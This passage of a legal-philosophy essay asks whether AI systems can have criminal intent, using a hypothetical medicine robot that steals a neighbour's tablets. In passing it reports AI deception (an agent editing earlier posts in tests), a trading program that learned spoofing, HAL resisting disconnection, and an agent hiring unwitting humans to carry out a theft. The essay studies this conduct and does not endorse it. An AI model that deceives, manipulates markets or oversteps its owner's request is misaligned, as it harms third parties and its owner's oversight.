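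He is right that a fraudster must keep track of what is true and what other people might believe. But this probably doesn't require consciousness. The AI agent that edited its earlier posts in the British tests was adjusting its story to its readers, whether or not it experienced anything.

The Model Penal Code gives Melissaris some support, since it refers to a "conscious object" and to someone who "consciously disregards" a risk. But its drafters were separating people who notice a risk from people who don't. They had no reason to consider a machine that registers a risk and feels nothing, so their wording doesn't settle the matter. King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, say it is contentious whether a machine can act voluntarily, partly because lawyers haven't agreed on what "voluntary" means for people.

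King and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a trading program in a simulated market learned by trial and error to make money by placing false orders that misled other traders. This is called spoofing, and it is an offence only if the trader places an order intending to cancel it. If no machine can intend anything, a program that learns to spoof by itself commits no offence, and neither does its owner unless he intended it. This gives lawmakers a reason either to recognise some equivalent of intention in machines or to rewrite the offence, though it doesn't prove that machines have intentions.

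### If the machine is excused, is the psychopath?

Nerantzi reports that Carissa Véliz argues algorithms can't be moral agents because they aren't sentient. They don't know what it is like to be hurt, so they can't feel for a victim or hold back to avoid guilt. Many writers infer that machines shouldn't be criminally responsible either. Nerantzi tests this reasoning by comparing machines with psychopaths, who also lack guilt and compassion.

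Some philosophers and lawyers want to excuse psychopaths. They argue that blame is a burden, and that it is unfair to place it on someone who can repeat moral language but can't respond to moral reasons. Others reply that psychopaths know what they are doing and can explain it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon says that a person who can't see why injuring someone counts against an action still holds that it doesn't, and we can blame him for that. In practice, courts side with the second group, since the insanity defence generally doesn't cover psychopathy.

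Anyone who excuses the medicine robot only because it lacks moral emotions should be ready to excuse a psychopathic murderer too. One could reply that sentience makes the difference. A psychopath can suffer and has a life that can go well or badly, and as far as anyone knows, neither is true of the robot. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that responsibility requires moral emotions.

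Lagioia and Sartor draw the opposite conclusion from comparing machines with psychopaths. They argue that the main reason not to punish psychopaths is that it may violate their rights, and machines have no rights. In their view, a machine might be responsible if it could understand the law and take penalties into account, even without moral motivation. They call the idea speculative and don't recommend punishing machines today.

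### HAL and the corporation

In his 1997 essay *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?*, Daniel Dennett discussed whether HAL, the computer that murders most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could be morally responsible. Dennett thought that chess computers had simple beliefs and desires, but that moral responsibility also required higher-order ones, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs or about what other people want. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, showed little sign of these. HAL, as the film portrays it, seems to have them, so it could in principle be guilty. It might also have excuses, because its orders conflicted and the crew were planning to disconnect it. A medicine robot that only predicts when the neighbour will be out is much closer to Deep Blue than to HAL.

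Companies have no bodies and can't feel hunger or jealousy, but courts already convict them of crimes that require intent. Volkswagen, for example, pleaded guilty to such crimes. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent was never simply a report of what went on in someone's mind, because courts infer or impute it, and sometimes treat it as a useful fiction, to assign blame and manage risk.

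American courts have sometimes combined what different employees know to decide what their company knows. In 1987 an appeal court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for wilfully failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them. *Operational Agency* (2026) extends this approach to AI by treating a system's goal-directedness as the equivalent of company policy. For example, a reward function designed to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe.

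A reward function would certainly be evidence about the person who wrote it. It is weaker evidence about the system, since a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue the score it was trained on. Ashton raises the more general doubt that companies may be able to intend things only because the people in them do. The comparison with companies therefore shows that a defendant doesn't need drives of its own to have intent in law, but not that intent could exist if nobody involved had drives.

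### When the machine hires the burglar

Suppose the medicine robot can't climb the neighbour's stairs. It uses an app to hire a man for ten pounds, gives him her address and tells him that the tablets in her bathroom belong to the robot's owner. He fetches them in good faith.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a website, RentAHuman, where AI agents can already advertise jobs for people. One agent offered work to anyone who would meet its user at a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into jobs that each look just as harmless.

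When a person tricks somebody else into committing a crime, English courts treat the one who was tricked as an "innocent agent" and convict the one who planned it. In this case, the man knew nothing, and the robot's owner had asked only for a full cabinet. The robot made the plan, but Krook argues that it can't be guilty because the law doesn't regard it as a person with a mind. On that view, nobody would be guilty of the theft. A similar problem arises if the user is anonymous and nobody knows what he asked for. If he told a team of AI agents to commit a crime, he is plainly guilty, but investigators may struggle to trace the order back to him through the agents and the people they hired.

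The gap also affects human accomplices. A person can normally be guilty of helping with or encouraging a crime only if somebody commits it. Ashton points out that what a machine does isn't legally a crime, so its owner can't be an accessory to it, even if he guessed what it would do and let it go ahead. If courts recognised intent in machines, they might find it easier to convict human accomplices.

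Krook would close the gap by changing human liability. He proposes that users and the people they hire be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly getting around an AI system's safeguards would be a separate offence that does require intent. The proposal would give owners a reason to be careful, but it might also punish the man who fetched the tablets in good faith, depending on what counts as common knowledge.

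### What courts and legislatures have decided

No court or legislature appears to have recognised criminal intent in an AI system. The closest English case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021. His chatbot companion, Sarai, had replied "That's very wise" when he told it he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen.

According to Krook, the judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 found that encouragement from the chatbot, Sarai, was part of the reason for the crime, but didn't decide whether the chatbot was culpable. Krook thinks that a human friend who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Very little encouragement is needed, and in a 1997 case the court suggested that a husband would have given enough by replying "oh goody" to a man who said he was going to kill the husband's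 wife. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime, and Sarai may have been agreeing with Chail as it would have with almost anything.

In 2020, in the civil case *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had caused two trading programs to trade at about 250 times the normal rate. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because one side must have known that the other was mistaken. The court looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output.

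That approach would be hard to apply to the medicine robot. Its finished policy may also be deterministic, but it came from training, so no programmer decided that the robot should go next door.

Some legislatures have moved in the opposite direction from Hallevy. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. In California, people who develop or use an AI system can no longer defend a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

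### Intention and punishment

Under existing law, someone can intend a crime without deserving punishment. In England, a nine-year-old who spends a week planning to steal a bicycle intends to steal it, but can't be guilty because the age of criminal responsibility is ten. Nerantzi also distinguishes having the mental element of a crime from being a responsible person, and thinks the second requirement is the greater obstacle to convicting a machine.

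The lack of desire matters mostly to the second question too, unless one agrees with Melissaris that even a criminal act requires consciousness. How much it matters depends on what punishment is for. A goal is enough for deterrence. If a fine lowered the robot's score, the robot would include it in its calculations, as Becker's burglar does. Lagioia and Sartor suggest that the owner of a trading program could subtract any fines from the money the program tries to maximise. Engineers can also correct a machine directly, though, which they can't do with a burglar, so it is unclear why anyone would fine the machine.

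Punishing an offender because he deserves it is different, since the punishment has to make him worse off. OpenAI deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, but nobody seems to think the model got what it deserved. If a judge ordered the medicine robot locked in a cupboard for a year, the punishment would fall on its owner, who would lose its help.
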